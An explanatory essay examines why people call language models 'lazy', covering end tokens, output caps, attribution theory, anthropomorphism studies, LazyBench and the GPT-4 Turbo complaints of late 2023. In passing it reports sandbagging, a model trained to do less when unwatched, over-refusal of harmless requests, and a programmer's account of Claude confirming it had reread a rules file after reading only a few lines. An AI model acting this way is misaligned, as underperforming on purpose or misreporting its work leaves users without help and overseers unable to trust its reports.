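# Calling AI systems lazy: what the word explains and where it misleads

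## What calling a model lazy claims, and how a response comes to end

People call a large language model lazy when it does less than they asked for no good reason they can see. A language model is a program that continues text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models trained to answer users in conversation. The complaint covers code with missing functions, essays a third of the requested length, lists that stop early, and tasks the model declines. A neutral name for this is unfinished work, meaning output that covers less than the user requested or a task the model does not attempt.

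Suppose a user pastes in 40 entries from a Portuguese dictionary of fishing terms and asks for an English version of each. The model translates 12 competently, writes "and so on", and stops. "Lazy" is the obvious word. We would say the same of a junior translator who handed in that page, and we would mean that she could have done the other 28, knew her employer wanted them, and did not feel like it. Anyone who believes this about the model will respond as they would to her, by complaining or by offering a reward.

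Researchers sometimes use the word to describe a response without proposing a cause. Ma and Liu (2025), in *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models*, define laziness as "premature truncation of responses or partial compliance with multi-part requests". One of their examples is a reply in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, supplied five of the eight items they had requested. In that sense the 12 entries are lazy by definition, but calling them lazy doesn't explain why the model stopped there. Whether laziness could also be the cause depends partly on how a model comes to end a response.

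### How a response ends

A model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step it assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. The surrounding software picks one and adds it to the text, and the model computes the next set of probabilities. One token in the vocabulary, the end token, closes the response. *Large Language Models* (2026), a mathematical account of these systems, treats it as a vocabulary item that appears at some step, after which padding fills the remaining positions. The end token is therefore an alternative to ordinary words at every step. After the twelfth fishing term, "and so on" was a plausible continuation, and after that phrase the end token was far more probable than it would have been halfway through entry 13.

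If the service sets no length limit, an answer ends when the model produces the end token. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (2026) examines ways a company that charges by the token could pad its models' answers. The interventions sharply lowered the average probability of the end token, which made the text more likely to continue. A provider can therefore lengthen a response without giving the model anything we would call a motive.

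The software can also end a response. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) gives the recorded length as min(*T*, *C*), where *T* is the length at which the model would have finished and *C* is the cap on output tokens. If *C* is smaller, the text breaks off there, possibly before any answer has appeared. Developers can usually tell which happened. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, part of its documentation for Claude models, lists the labels that accompany responses: "end_turn" for a natural end and "max_tokens" for a response that hit the cap. Refusals and responses that filled the context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once, have their own labels. For a capped response, Anthropic advises raising the cap or asking for a continuation, and for a refusal it usually advises retrying on another model.

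The 12 entries would almost certainly carry the label for a natural end, since a cap rarely falls just after a tidy "and so on". But the label shows only that the model ended the response itself, not why. Anthropic describes an extreme case in which developers who connect Claude to a tool, such as a calculator, sometimes get back an empty reply of two or three tokens, labelled as a natural end. The company traces many of these replies to developers inserting extra text after every tool result. The conversation history then shows the user speaking at each of those points, and the model continues the pattern by ending its turn. Sending the empty reply back doesn't help, but removing the extra text prevents the problem.

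Instructions also shift the probabilities. A system prompt is text that the developer places before the user's conversation. The model computes from all the text it is given, so a line there asking for short answers makes an early end more likely, and the user may never see that line. *Say Less, Mean Better* (2026) combines this kind of instruction with a direct boost to the end token's score once an answer runs past its expected length. The method includes checks against stopping mid-structure, but an answer can still end at a suitable boundary and leave out something the user wanted, as happened with entries 13 to 40.

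Training sets the probabilities, and it can set them badly. He, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Continue and When to Stop*, studied a method in which a "student" model learns from a "teacher", a frozen copy of itself that can see the reference solution to each problem. They gave 500 problems to a small open model, Qwen3-1.7B. The student failed 236, of which the teacher solved 210. In 93 of those 210, the student's attempt was shorter than the teacher's. The researchers deleted the end token from these 93 attempts and let the teacher continue from where the student had stopped. It continued in 51 cases and reached the right answer in 34. So more than a third of the short failures could still have led to a correct answer, at least when continued by a copy that had seen the solution; the student alone might have recovered fewer.

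The gap between the student's and teacher's probabilities for the end token widened during training. The same training also produced the opposite fault, answers that repeated themselves until they hit the length limit, which nobody would call lazy. He et al. suggest that the method gives the choice between stopping and continuing too little weight among the other token choices. When they added one training term for that choice and another against repetition, the small model's average accuracy on three mathematics competitions was 4.84 percentage points higher than with the original method.

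Most language models write from left to right, but a diffusion language model starts with a whole block of undecided positions and fills them in over repeated passes. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) describes how one such model responded when asked to explain photosynthesis in two sentences. After the first pass, the model had already determined with near certainty that every position after the 55th would be empty, but it had not yet determined the words. When a model sets an answer's length before its words, growing tired of writing cannot explain why the answer is short.

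### Physical, design and intentional stances

So far, this section has described how a response stops in terms of how people built and trained the model. Calling the model lazy is folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining behaviour by beliefs, wants, feelings and character. In *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971) gave the standard account of how these two kinds of description relate. He imagined someone playing against a chess computer and trying to predict its moves.

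A chess player taking what Dennett called the physical stance would predict a computer's move by tracing its physical state through the laws of nature, which would work in principle but take far too long. From the design stance, she would rely on what the program's parts are for and assume that they work, as one does when predicting that a typewriter's bell will ring near the margin. From the intentional stance, she would credit the computer with information and goals and work out the most rational move given these. Dennett thought that the best chess computers had already become too complicated for even their designers to predict from the design stance, so a human opponent did better to treat them rather like an intelligent person.

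Dennett considered the choice of stance pragmatic, "not intrinsically right or wrong", and thought one could switch at will. He expected the intentional stance to be useful where there is reason to think a system is well designed for its goals and where the other stances are impractical. It fails where the design has weaknesses, because it assumes there are none. He assigned the intentional stance to the machine's opponent, the design stance to someone redesigning it, and the physical stance to the repairman. A user with 28 missing translations is closer to the redesigner than to the opponent, because she wants to change what the machine does next.

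The computer scientist John McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, was more willing to allow mental language in repair work. In his view, ascribing a belief or a want to a machine is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps someone understand the machine's structure, predict its behaviour, or repair or improve it. For instance, a programmer may diagnose a fault as a false belief, then study only enough of the code to find how the program stores that belief and what produced it. One of McCarthy's examples resembles a complaint about laziness. He asked when a customer might legitimately think that a booking machine knows they want a reservation to Boston, and "it can give it to me, but it won't".

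Philosophers dispute whether such descriptions are ever literally true of a machine, but users can judge whether they are useful without settling that, and they often are. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) gives the example of a programmer who realises that Google's model Gemini is confused because it "thinks" her project uses one software tool when it uses another. Describing the error this way leads her straight to a remedy, which is to put the correct tool in the prompt and try again.

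Calling a model lazy attributes a desire to it, and desires are harder to identify. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that knowing any two of an agent's beliefs, desires and actions helps one guess the third. With animals, observers can largely assume desires for food, safety and mates. With language models, they are much less sure which desires to assume, if any, and the beliefs also shift with context, so two of the three are missing.

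Dennett noticed that when an intentional prediction fails, people suppose that the other party lacked some information or weighs its goals differently, long before they doubt its rationality. The user with the dictionary does the same. She cannot believe that the model missed the number 40, so she concludes that it cares more about sparing itself effort than about the job. If the junior translator had stopped at 12, her lifetime of knowing people who like to avoid effort would support that conclusion, but her only evidence about the model is the 12 entries.

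### The marks of laziness

More evidence would have to come from the other things that are true of lazy people. The psychiatrist Neel Burton (2014), in *How to Go From Lazy to Idle*, defines a lazy person as someone who can do what she ought to do but holds back because of the effort. She may then do the job badly, do something easier, or do nothing.

It also needs a condition about excuses. In *Why being 'lazy' at work may be a good thing*, the philosopher Katrien Devolder observes that nearly everyone could achieve more by trying harder, so if holding back were enough to make someone lazy, we would all be lazy most of the time. On her account, lazy people hold back without a good reason, as when someone does less than her job requires because she can't be bothered. Spending a quiet weekend to be ready for Monday, or limiting effort because of a chronic illness, doesn't count as laziness.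 For a model, a developer's instruction to keep answers short would surely count as a reason. The model that produced the 12 entries would then have been following the developer's instruction rather than the user's.

The psychologist Michael Inzlicht, interviewed in Down To Earth's *Seven Sins*, holds that all people, and other animals too, prefer to exert less effort for the same reward, but that people differ in how much they value a given reward. His son plays football all the time and does not care for reading and thinking, which Inzlicht enjoys, and Inzlicht considers neither of them lazy. He regards "lazy" as more a moral judgement than a scientific term. His account still predicts that someone who is holding back to save effort should do more if the reward is larger or the task more interesting.

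Being watched should also make a lazy person work harder. In 1913 Maximilien Ringelmann reported that men pulling a rope together pulled with less force than the sum of their individual efforts, and that the shortfall grew with the size of the group. *Collaborating with Virtual Assistants in Organizations* describes the experiment and notes that this "social loafing" can shrink when people believe that someone is measuring their own performance. *Making better decisions in groups* lists as one cause the belief that nobody can identify one's contribution. The subjects were ordinary volunteers, most of whom nobody would call lazy, but the findings link holding back effort to the chance of getting away with it.

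A language model can be trained to show that pattern. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) used training examples to make a model complete only some items of a list when its system prompt indicates that nobody reviews its answers. A translator who slackens when the editor is away behaves in much the same way. But a learned response to a phrase in the prompt would produce this behaviour just as well as a wish to avoid effort. Slackening when unwatched would therefore be evidence that a model is lazy, but not proof.

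Laziness is also a matter of habit. *The many faces of laziness* (2024), a philosophical study of what society owes to the lazy, distinguishes four kinds and uses the word "often" in defining three of them. In the kind closest to the user's complaint, a person often believes that acting now would be best, knows that it will take effort, and fails to act for lack of motivation, with no standard excuse such as depression. In another kind, a person's wish to avoid effort leads her to believe that the task is not worth doing. In a third, a person likes leisure disproportionately and so works too little. This third kind is hard to find in language models, because a model that produces the end token does not go on to do something it likes better.

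The remaining kind of laziness is a strong reluctance to make an effort. People who have it may still overcome it every time, so a translator who is lazy in this way could deliver all 40 entries. Unfinished work is therefore neither necessary for laziness nor enough to establish it, and one short list is weak evidence about character. If the same model writes a 3,000-word essay on request and cuts short only its lists, the user has found a habit specific to lists.

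### Inability, tiredness, refusal and sandbagging

The simplest alternative to laziness is that the model was unable to do the task. The user can check by asking for entries 13 to 40 on their own. If the translations are good, the model could do each of them, though this doesn't quite show that it could do all 40 at once. Ma and Liu cite work by Harada and colleagues, who found that a model's chance of following every instruction in a prompt falls roughly exponentially as the number of instructions grows. A model that misses some instructions may therefore have been unable to follow them all together, even if it could follow each one separately.

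Tiredness grows with work and lifts with rest. A model's answers sometimes get worse late in a long conversation, which can look like tiredness, but by then the model has more text to take into account. Du and colleagues lengthened the input with irrelevant material and found that accuracy fell by between 14% and 85%, even when the model could find all the information it needed. A break doesn't help, because if the user returns to the same conversation after lunch, the model computes from the same text with the same parameters. If she instead opens a new conversation right away and pastes in only the remaining entries, the clutter is gone.

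A refusal depends on the content of a request, not the effort it takes. Developers train or instruct models to decline certain kinds of request, so a model can refuse a ten-second job and accept one that takes an hour. Smith and colleagues point out that models differ widely in whether they reason about a request before refusing or merely react to some feature that resembles a forbidden request. In the second case, the model may decline harmless work, which looks like unwillingness to a user who cannot see what triggered the refusal.

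Sandbagging, deliberately performing below one's ability for a strategic reason, comes closest to laziness, because a sandbagger too could do better and chooses not to. The two differ in the purpose of the poor performance. Smith and colleagues mention an AI system that underperforms on a test because it reasons that a low score makes its release more likely. Such a system should do badly wherever a bad result serves its goal, on short tasks as well as long ones, and it might put effort into doing badly. They argue that to establish this kind of behaviour, researchers have to vary what the model believes about its situation and see whether its behaviour changes accordingly. They compare a dog that whines at the door as if it needed to go out and then plays in the garden. If it keeps whining at an owner who plainly no longer believes it, it has probably just learned that whining opens the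 door.

### What should help with the 40 entries

Each explanation of the missing 28 entries implies a different remedy, so each can be tested. One explanation is a length prior, a model's learned tendency to produce responses of a certain length for a certain kind of request. Another is a product constraint, a limit or default in the software around the model, such as an output cap or a line in the system prompt. A third is a misjudged budget, in which the model ended its response early as though it had less room left than it did.

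| If the cause is | The model stopped at 12 because | This should help | This should not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laziness | it could have gone on and preferred to spare itself the effort | a reward or a reproach | a higher output cap |
| A length prior | its training favours answers of about that length for such a request | splitting the job into four requests of ten entries | a reward |
| A refusal rule | a rule covers the material, say long extracts from a copyrighted dictionary | different content, such as entries the user wrote herself | splitting the job |
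| A product constraint | a cap cut it off, or the system prompt asked for brevity | raising the cap or removing the line | a reproach |
| A misjudged budget | it closed the list as though space were running out | stating how much room is left | a reward |

The tests are harder to interpret in practice than in a table, because a scolding is also part of the text the model computes from. Suppose a user writes, "You stopped at 12, which is useless to me; translate all 40 and leave none out," and the full list arrives. Either the scolding or the clearer instruction could have caused the change. To find out which, the user would have to send the instruction without the scolding and compare the results, preferably several times, because the software usually picks tokens partly at random and the same prompt can yield 12 entries once and 40 the next time.

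Splitting the job into four requests for ten entries is a more informative test. The total is still 40 translations, so a worker who was saving effort overall would have no more reason to finish them. If all four responses are complete, a length prior becomes the better guess, though a model that loses track of long lists would also improve. Changing the cap gives a result that is easier to interpret, because the cap acts from outside the model. If a higher cap brings the missing entries, the model's willingness was not the cause. Developers can often skip that test by reading the label on the response, but someone using a chat window usually sees only the 12 entries and the words "and so on".

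## Why users reach for the word

A user who asks for 40 translations and receives 12 could suspect an output cap, a line in the system prompt or a learned habit of keeping to a certain length. She is more likely to think of laziness first, partly because of how people explain one another's failures.

The psychologist Bernard Weiner studied those explanations from the 1970s on, often in schools. His attribution theory sorts the causes of a failure by whether they lie inside the person, whether they last, and whether the person controls them. If a pupil fails because she lacks ability, the cause is internal but she can't control it, and other people tend to feel sorry for her. If she fails because she didn't try, she could have controlled the cause, and they tend to be angry. Weiner treated a single lapse of effort as temporary and laziness as lasting, so people who call her lazy are both blaming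 her and predicting that she won't try next time.

The theory fits how users treat a model they consider lazy. They scold it or promise it rewards, which makes sense only if the model controls the cause of its behavior.

People also tend to explain behaviour by character before they consider circumstances. In an experiment by Edward Jones and Victor Harris (1967), students read essays for or against Fidel Castro and judged what the writers really thought. Even students who knew the writer had been assigned a side took the essay as a sign of the writer's own opinion. The Gauntlet (2024), a Canadian student newspaper, describes a similar argument by Devon Price, author of *Laziness Does Not Exist*. Price holds that society is quick to blame poverty, drug use or depression on laziness and overlooks causes such as unaffordable living costs. The mistake is even easier to make with a language model,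 because most of the circumstances are hidden. Unlike the students, who knew about the assigned side, a user can't allow for a hidden instruction telling the model to be brief.

### Seeing a person in the program

People tend to attribute human qualities, emotions or intentions to things that aren't human, which is called anthropomorphism. The review *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI* (2026) notes that conversation strengthens this tendency. Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed in 2007 that it has three sources: people know far more about people than about anything else, they want to predict and make sense of what is around them, and they want company.

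The first two apply directly to unfinished work. Most users have never heard of an end token, but they have known dozens of people who cut corners. They also need to know whether the next list they ask for will be complete, and folk psychology lets them predict this quickly. Such predictions are often good. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* points out that people can predict much of what ChatGPT will write by treating it as a helpful, honest assistant with matching beliefs and goals. The wish for company probably matters less to someone annoyed about missing code.

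A user who types "stop being lazy" hasn't necessarily concluded that the model has an inner life. *The Embodied Hijack* cites a systematic review in which users consistently ascribed beliefs, intentions and goals to artificial systems even though they acknowledged that the systems had none. They did so most reliably when the system used language and responded to their actions.

What people believe about language models depends partly on what they hear about them. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, divided 470 American adults without AI expertise into four groups. Three of the groups each watched a different video, under five minutes long, which presented language models as machines that predict the next word, as tools for various tasks, or as companions to talk to. The researchers modelled the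 videos on Dennett's physical, design and intentional stances. The fourth group watched nothing. Everyone then rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how capable language models are of 40 things, such as remembering, having intentions and feeling tired.

*Portraying Large Language Models as Machines, Tools, or Companions*, an earlier account of the same experiment by Chen, Kim and colleagues, reports average ratings of 3.37 for the companion group, 2.80 for the machine group, 2.90 for the tool group and 2.89 for those who saw no video. A second study, with 604 people, found the same pattern nine months later. A few minutes of talk about friendship raised the ratings, but an explanation of next-word prediction didn't reliably lower them. If that carries over to complaints, teaching users how a model works may do little to stop them calling it lazy.

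The 40 ratings also show which parts of the idea of laziness people are ready to apply to a language model. Capacities of the mind, which included making choices and working toward a goal, averaged 4.68. Bodily sensations and self-initiated behaviour averaged 1.66, and people who had seen no video rated feeling tired lower than everything else in that group except hunger. Most participants seem to have thought that a language model makes choices but doesn't get tired.

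Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming found a similar split when they asked 300 US residents whether ChatGPT could have conscious experiences. Two-thirds allowed it some degree of consciousness, according to University of Waterloo's *Is AI conscious?* (2024). Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'* reports that people who used such tools more often were more likely to do so. Familiarity therefore doesn't seem to stop people from seeing a mind in ChatGPT, though people already inclined to see one may use it more.

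In a later study, *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked 410 Americans to rate ChatGPT on 20 mental states, from 1 to 100. States related to intelligence, including deciding and planning, averaged 59, while states related to experience, such as enjoyment and resentment, averaged 12. In this study, 43% ruled out consciousness altogether, up from 33% in the survey 13 months earlier, although the later study also included a task in which participants took advice.

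A failure looks more controllable when whoever failed seems able to decide and plan. In the University of Waterloo's announcement of the 2024 survey, Colombatto described planning, acting intentionally and self-control as essential to moral responsibility. Belief in consciousness may add to the impression of control. In *Consciousness, free will, and moral responsibility*, 179 people read about a humanoid robot and rated whether it had free will. The average rating was 4.98 when the story presented the robot as conscious and 2.97 when it didn't. But none of these researchers asked about laziness. They measured the beliefs that a charge of laziness would draw on, and it is still a guess that people who hold those beliefs make the charge more often.

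### How people judge a machine's effort

There seems to be no published experiment in which people rate how lazy a language model is. The closest work is a study of response time, *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*. Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) gave 240 people three writing or advice tasks to do with help from GPT-4o. They delayed the start of every reply until 2, 9 or 20 seconds had passed, depending on the group. The 2-second group rated the replies 5.76 out of 7 for thoughtfulness, the 9-second group 6.09 and the 20-second group 6.11.

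Of the 140 participants who noticed a delay, 43 took it as a sign that the model was thinking or processing, while 63 said it made little or no difference to them. The delay was unrelated to the model's work, because the software was only holding text in memory until the time was up. The effect was small, and the wait didn't change how often people prompted the model. Still, it suggests that some users judge effort by response time, as they would with a colleague who hands back a report after five minutes. To these users, both the length and the speed of a short, quick reply would suggest carelessness.

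*Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026) collected laziness ratings of people rather than AI systems. The more someone had used a language model for a task, the lazier others rated them (correlation 0.49). Participants could also "burn" other people's money, and those who saw more laziness burned more of it (correlation 0.43). Weiner's theory predicts this link between low effort and punishment, but the researchers warn that participants may have adjusted their ratings to match how much money they had already burned.

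### Yesterday's success, excuses and confessions

Perhaps the most persuasive evidence of laziness in the exchange itself is that the same model did the same job yesterday. A translator's ability hardly changes overnight, so if she delivered 40 entries on Monday and 12 on Tuesday, a good guess is that she made less effort. With a model, chance alone can produce the difference. Suppose a model completes a certain list in seven attempts out of ten. Of 1,000 users who ask for the list on two successive days, about 210 will get the full list on the first day and a short one on the second (0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21). Those 210 have good evidence that the model can do the job, so it will look to them as though it has stopped trying. The provider may also have changed the model or its instructions in between, as many users suspected when they complained about GPT-4 Turbo in late 2023.

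Models also produce reasons for stopping, such as "remaining entries omitted for brevity". From a human translator, this would be an excuse. But manuals and textbooks often contain such phrases, and a model trained on them can produce one wherever a list breaks off, whatever the actual cause. Sometimes the phrase is accurate because the system prompt asked for brevity.

When a user writes "you're being lazy", the model may agree and apologise. Remarks like these make a model seem more like a person. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* cites research in which phrases such as "I might be wrong" led people to see more consciousness in a model. *AI models as consciousness attributors* describes a survey in which self-reflection and emotional expression mattered more to people's estimates of a model's consciousness than apparent knowledge did, although the same cue could raise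 one person's estimate and lower another's.

A model's confession to being lazy is weak evidence about causes, because models agree so readily. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 73 experienced users of agents, which are language models that run in a loop, using tools and taking many steps towards a goal. Of the 17 users asked about agents deferring to the user against the evidence, 15 had experienced it. Of the 16 asked about excessive flattery or apology, 13 were familiar with it. A user could test a confession by calling a complete list lazy and seeing whether the model apologises for that too.

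*Claude's malicious compliance and normalization of deviance*, a programmer's account from 2026, contains a confession of this kind. The programmer had set up an automatic reminder that periodically told Claude to reread a file of coding rules and confirm that it had. Claude opened the right file each time, but in one conversation it began using a setting that limited how many lines it read. Seven of these partial readings covered 30, 30, 15, 12, 5, 10 and 10 lines, and after each one Claude confirmed that it had reread the file. When the programmer asked for an explanation, Claude's reply included "it's a bad habit, not a one-off".

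Readers explained the same seven numbers in several ways. When questioned, Claude had traced the first shortcut to a moment when the reminder fired twice in a row, just after a full reading. The programmer suspected that training to save tokens encourages such shortcuts. One commenter thought skimming was sensible triage, since an emphatic order with no reason attached looks like pointless bureaucracy. Another said that Claude, like a blender, can't follow every instruction and shouldn't be expected to give a warning when it fails. Claude could have produced the line about a bad habit whichever explanation was right.

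The programmer hesitated to call models lazy because they write more code, more diligently, than the programmer ever could. But while the programmer was revising the post, Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's newest model, was asked to handle an unusual case in a program. It wrote code that detected the case and raised an error without fixing anything. "Never have I wanted to call it 'lazy' more," the programmer wrote.

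### Agents that stop early and agents that run on

People who use agents complain more about them doing too much than about them stopping early. Mittal and colleagues collected 163,487 posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 on eight Reddit forums, and used a language model to pick out 6,623 descriptions of agents mishandling a job. In 301 of these (4.5%), the agent had stopped before the task was complete. In 1,017 (15.4%), it had kept running without making progress, and in another 603 (9.1%), it had used far more time or money than the task warranted. One user described an agent that apologised 64 times and tried to stop itself 294 times.

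These are shares of complaints, and people post about what annoys or amuses them. The researchers also left out general grumbles such as "the agent is annoying", so a post that merely called an agent lazy would probably not count. How often a fault appeared on Reddit was unrelated to how many of the surveyed users had experienced it. In the survey, 11 of the 17 users who rated endless running had seen it happen, which confirms that it is common, at least among heavy users. Users rated early stopping as one of the milder faults, at 2.35 on a five-point severity scale. They tended to give higher ratings to faults they thought were hard to notice, and a list that ends at 12 is easy to notice.

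A wish to save effort would explain why some agents stop early, but not why others keep going after the task is finished. If agents are bad at recognising when a task is finished, both faults make sense, though the Reddit figures don't show whether the same models commit both. Users have no insult as handy as "lazy" for an agent that won't stop, which may be one reason stopping early sounds more like a character flaw.

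### A different laziness in LazyBench

Researchers have also used the word for behaviour in which the model leaves nothing out. In *Difficult Task Yes but Simple Task No*, Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2024) studied multimodal models, which take images as well as text. When they asked GPT-4V, an OpenAI model, whether a man in a picture was wearing a beige cap, it wrongly answered yes. When they asked it to describe the cap, it gave the right colour. They called this inconsistency "model laziness" and built a test for it, LazyBench, with 101 images and four questions about each: a yes/no question, a multiple-choice question, a short-answer question and a request for a description.

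GPT-4V answered 29% of the yes/no questions correctly and gave correct descriptions about 70% of the time. The newer GPT-4o scored 60% and 84%. The gap is this large partly because of how the researchers chose the questions. They kept ones that GPT-4V had got wrong, and the correct yes/no answer was always "no", so any model biased towards "yes" would look lazy. They dropped one small model from the comparison because it answered yes to nearly everything. But the gap also appeared with ordinary questions from an existing benchmark. Another model, LLaVA-1.5-13B, got 192 of 1,000 yes/no questions wrong, but could correctly describe the relevant part of the picture in 79 of those cases.

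Zhao and colleagues also report that stronger models tend to be lazier. Their "lazy rate" is the share of a model's wrong answers that go with a correct description, and GPT-4o had the highest on yes/no questions, at 75%. But a model that describes pictures better will score as lazier on this measure even if its yes/no answers are no worse. If mistakes on the two tasks were unrelated, the lazy rate would equal the share of correct descriptions, which was 84% for GPT-4o. The two numbers are almost the same for GPT-4V, and for Claude 3 they are 62% and 59%.

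When the researchers had GPT-4V describe the subject before answering, its accuracy on the yes/no questions rose from 29% to 52%. Asking for more work would be an odd way to get better answers from a person who was saving effort, but it makes sense for a model because the description becomes part of the text from which it computes the answer.

Ma and Liu define laziness as giving truncated or partial responses, so a wrong "yes" wouldn't count, because it is a complete reply. A dictionary list that stops after 12 flawless entries wouldn't be lazy in the LazyBench sense. The two failures have little in common except that the model apparently could have done better. GPT-4o's lazy rate of 75% therefore doesn't indicate whether it will finish a list.

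### Laziness as a programmer's virtue

Among programmers the word can also be praise. Larry Wall, who designed the programming language Perl, named laziness, impatience and hubris as a programmer's three virtues. A programmer who is lazy in his sense will write a loop to avoid copying the same lines 40 times. Lee (2007), in *is laziness a programer's virtue?*, objected that the dictionary defines laziness as resistance to work, and that Wall was loosely describing a disposition to be economical.

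In *The peril of laziness lost* (April 2026), the software engineer Bryan Cantrill argued that language models lack the laziness Wall called a virtue. "Work costs nothing to an LLM," he wrote (quoted in Willison, 2026). People have limited time, so they look for simple designs that will spare them trouble later. A model has no such reason to keep designs simple, and if nobody checks it, it will go on adding code that makes systems larger but not better.

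Fowler (2026), in *Fragments*, quoted the same passage and added his own experience. While extending a program that generates his music playlists, he grew frustrated at how long it was taking and considered handing the job to a coding agent. Then he realised that he was building something he didn't need, and finished in a couple of dozen lines. He wondered whether an agent would have over-complicated the program in the same way, and whether he would have accepted it. Some of the Reddit complaints describe similar over-complication. One user's agent kept planning unnecessary components, including a new email service when one already existed. Another's called a language model separately for each of 50 items when a simple lookup would have been enough.

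Cantrill's argument is compatible with users' complaints that models are lazy, because an agent can write a needless email service and still leave half its functions empty. But his premise is a problem for those users. If work takes a model no effort, the model has no effort to save and can't be lazy in Burton's sense. The companies that run models, however, pay for the computing behind every token, and they can build that cost into training with a length penalty, which reduces the reward more as a response gets longer. A model trained this way may learn to cut its work short even if Cantrill is right that the work takes it no effort.

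## GPT-4 Turbo in the winter of 2023 to 2024

On 6 November 2023, OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper version of GPT-4 that could process far more text at once. By the end of the month, paying ChatGPT users were complaining that it had become lazy. Many suspected that OpenAI had made its answers shorter to save on computing.

Semafor's *Has ChatGPT really gotten lazy* describes two requests by Matthew Wensing, a startup founder. When he asked for a list of upcoming calendar dates, GPT-4 first suggested that he try a different tool. When he asked for about 50 lines of code, it wrote a few examples for him to use as a template for the rest. Wensing concluded that the model had become "more resistant to doing tedious work".

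Other users described similar problems. Rohit Krishnan asked for a table and got only its first three lines, according to his post in Digital Trends' *Here's why people are saying GPT-4 is getting 'lazy'* (2023). The app developer Nick Dobos asked for the game Pong in SwiftUI, Apple's toolkit for building apps, and got code with placeholders and to-do notes. ChatGPT kept adding them after he told it to leave them out. IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Users Accuse OpenAI Of Nerfing The AI Bot* reports that Eric Hartford asked for a program in the programming language Kotlin and got a list of steps for writing it himself. When he insisted on code, he got an incomplete program.

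Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, repeated some data analyses that he had run with ChatGPT in July. He found that GPT-4 could still do them but repeatedly responded with instructions for him to do the work himself. He called this evidence anecdotal, but it suggests that the model's behaviour had changed more than its abilities.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had drawn that distinction a few months earlier, when people were arguing over whether GPT-4 had got worse at mathematics. Researchers at Stanford and Berkeley had reported that its accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4% between March and June 2023. But *ChatGPT Ain't What It Used to Be* explains that every number in the test was prime, so a model would show the same drop if it only switched its usual answer from "prime" to "not prime". In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor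 quote an answer in which the March version lists all the divisors to check, checks none of them and says the number is prime. Despite its higher score, that version had also skipped the work, and its guess happened to be right.

Some complaints from that winter don't fit the word "lazy". Nagpaul (2024), in *Sam Altman says ChatGPT 'should now be much less lazy!'*, quotes a Reddit user who asked for three or four sentences at most and got ten. In *Why I Think GPT Is Now Lazy*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user thought the model was bored. Another, who worked with legal texts, found the new model wordier than GPT-4 and complained that it often stopped in mid-sentence. An output cap could explain those stops, but not a neat placeholder in the middle of a program.

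### OpenAI's reply in December

On 8 December, OpenAI (2023) responded from ChatGPT's account on X to feedback about GPT-4 "getting lazier". It said it had not updated the model since 11 November, had not intended the behaviour and was looking into fixing it. When users asked how a model could change without an update, OpenAI replied that it did not think the model had "somehow changed itself". It suggested that only some prompts might be giving worse results, and that customers and employees could take a long time to notice such a pattern.

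Blake quotes this explanation in *OpenAI confirms ChatGPT has been getting 'lazier'*, but also says that ChatGPT had become lazier because OpenAI hadn't updated it for a month, which wrongly implies that a model gets worse without regular updates.

The Decoder's *OpenAI looks into complaints about "lazy" ChatGPT with GPT-4* summarises posts in which OpenAI said that two training runs on the same data can produce models with noticeably different writing styles, refusals and test results. OpenAI tests each new model before release, partly with real users, to decide whether it improves on the last one. But a model that is better overall can still be worse at some tasks, such as writing out a long program in full.

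OpenAI's statement covered only the model. ChatGPT's answers also depended on its system prompt and tools, and Semafor reported that two OpenAI employees had attributed at least some of the November problems to a known software bug. Mollick pointed out that the mobile app used a different prompt, which produced shorter answers. OpenAI did have a motive to shorten answers. Shorter answers cost less to produce, and the company had just paused new subscriptions because demand exceeded its capacity. But Semafor found no evidence that the company had done so deliberately.

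### How complaints can grow while a model stays the same

A model's weights, the numbers set during training, don't wear out with use. The complaints continued, but if OpenAI didn't change the weights after 11 November, the model's tendency to finish programs was no weaker in December than in mid-November.

The simplest reason is that the November model was new, and users were comparing it with an older one. "Not updated since 11 November" is compatible with a sudden change at about that date. In *GPT-4 Turbo refusing to follow instructions*, another thread on the forum, a developer blamed the abbreviated output on the new model, which OpenAI offered to programmers as gpt-4-1106-preview. More people also started using the model over time. By late January, it was handling over 70% of the requests from programmers who paid for GPT-4.

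Even someone who used GPT-4 Turbo from the start might need weeks to notice a fault that affects only some prompts. Suppose the model leaves gaps in 2% of its answers, at random, and each user makes five requests a day. After one week, about 15% of users will have seen at least two answers with gaps, which may be enough to make them suspect a pattern. After three weeks, about 62% will have, so the number of people with a complaint will have quadrupled even though the model hasn't changed.

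Having a name for the fault probably adds to this. A programmer who finds a placeholder may fill it in and forget about it, but if she has read that ChatGPT is getting lazy, she sees it as another example of the fault. Peter Welinder, a vice president at OpenAI, suggested in July 2023 that heavy users may think the answers are getting worse when they aren't, according to Digital Trends. The forum user who thought the model was bored dated its attempts to "get out of work" to at least May and perhaps March, months before GPT-4 Turbo came out. Either the older models had the same fault or the user was reading it into earlier conversations.

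Still, users had reason to suspect changes they couldn't see. In June 2023, an OpenAI employee, Logan Kilpatrick, assured programmers that the models they called directly did not change without notice. The programmer Simon Willison (2023) noted that Kilpatrick hadn't mentioned ChatGPT, and suspected that OpenAI updated ChatGPT's models much more often.

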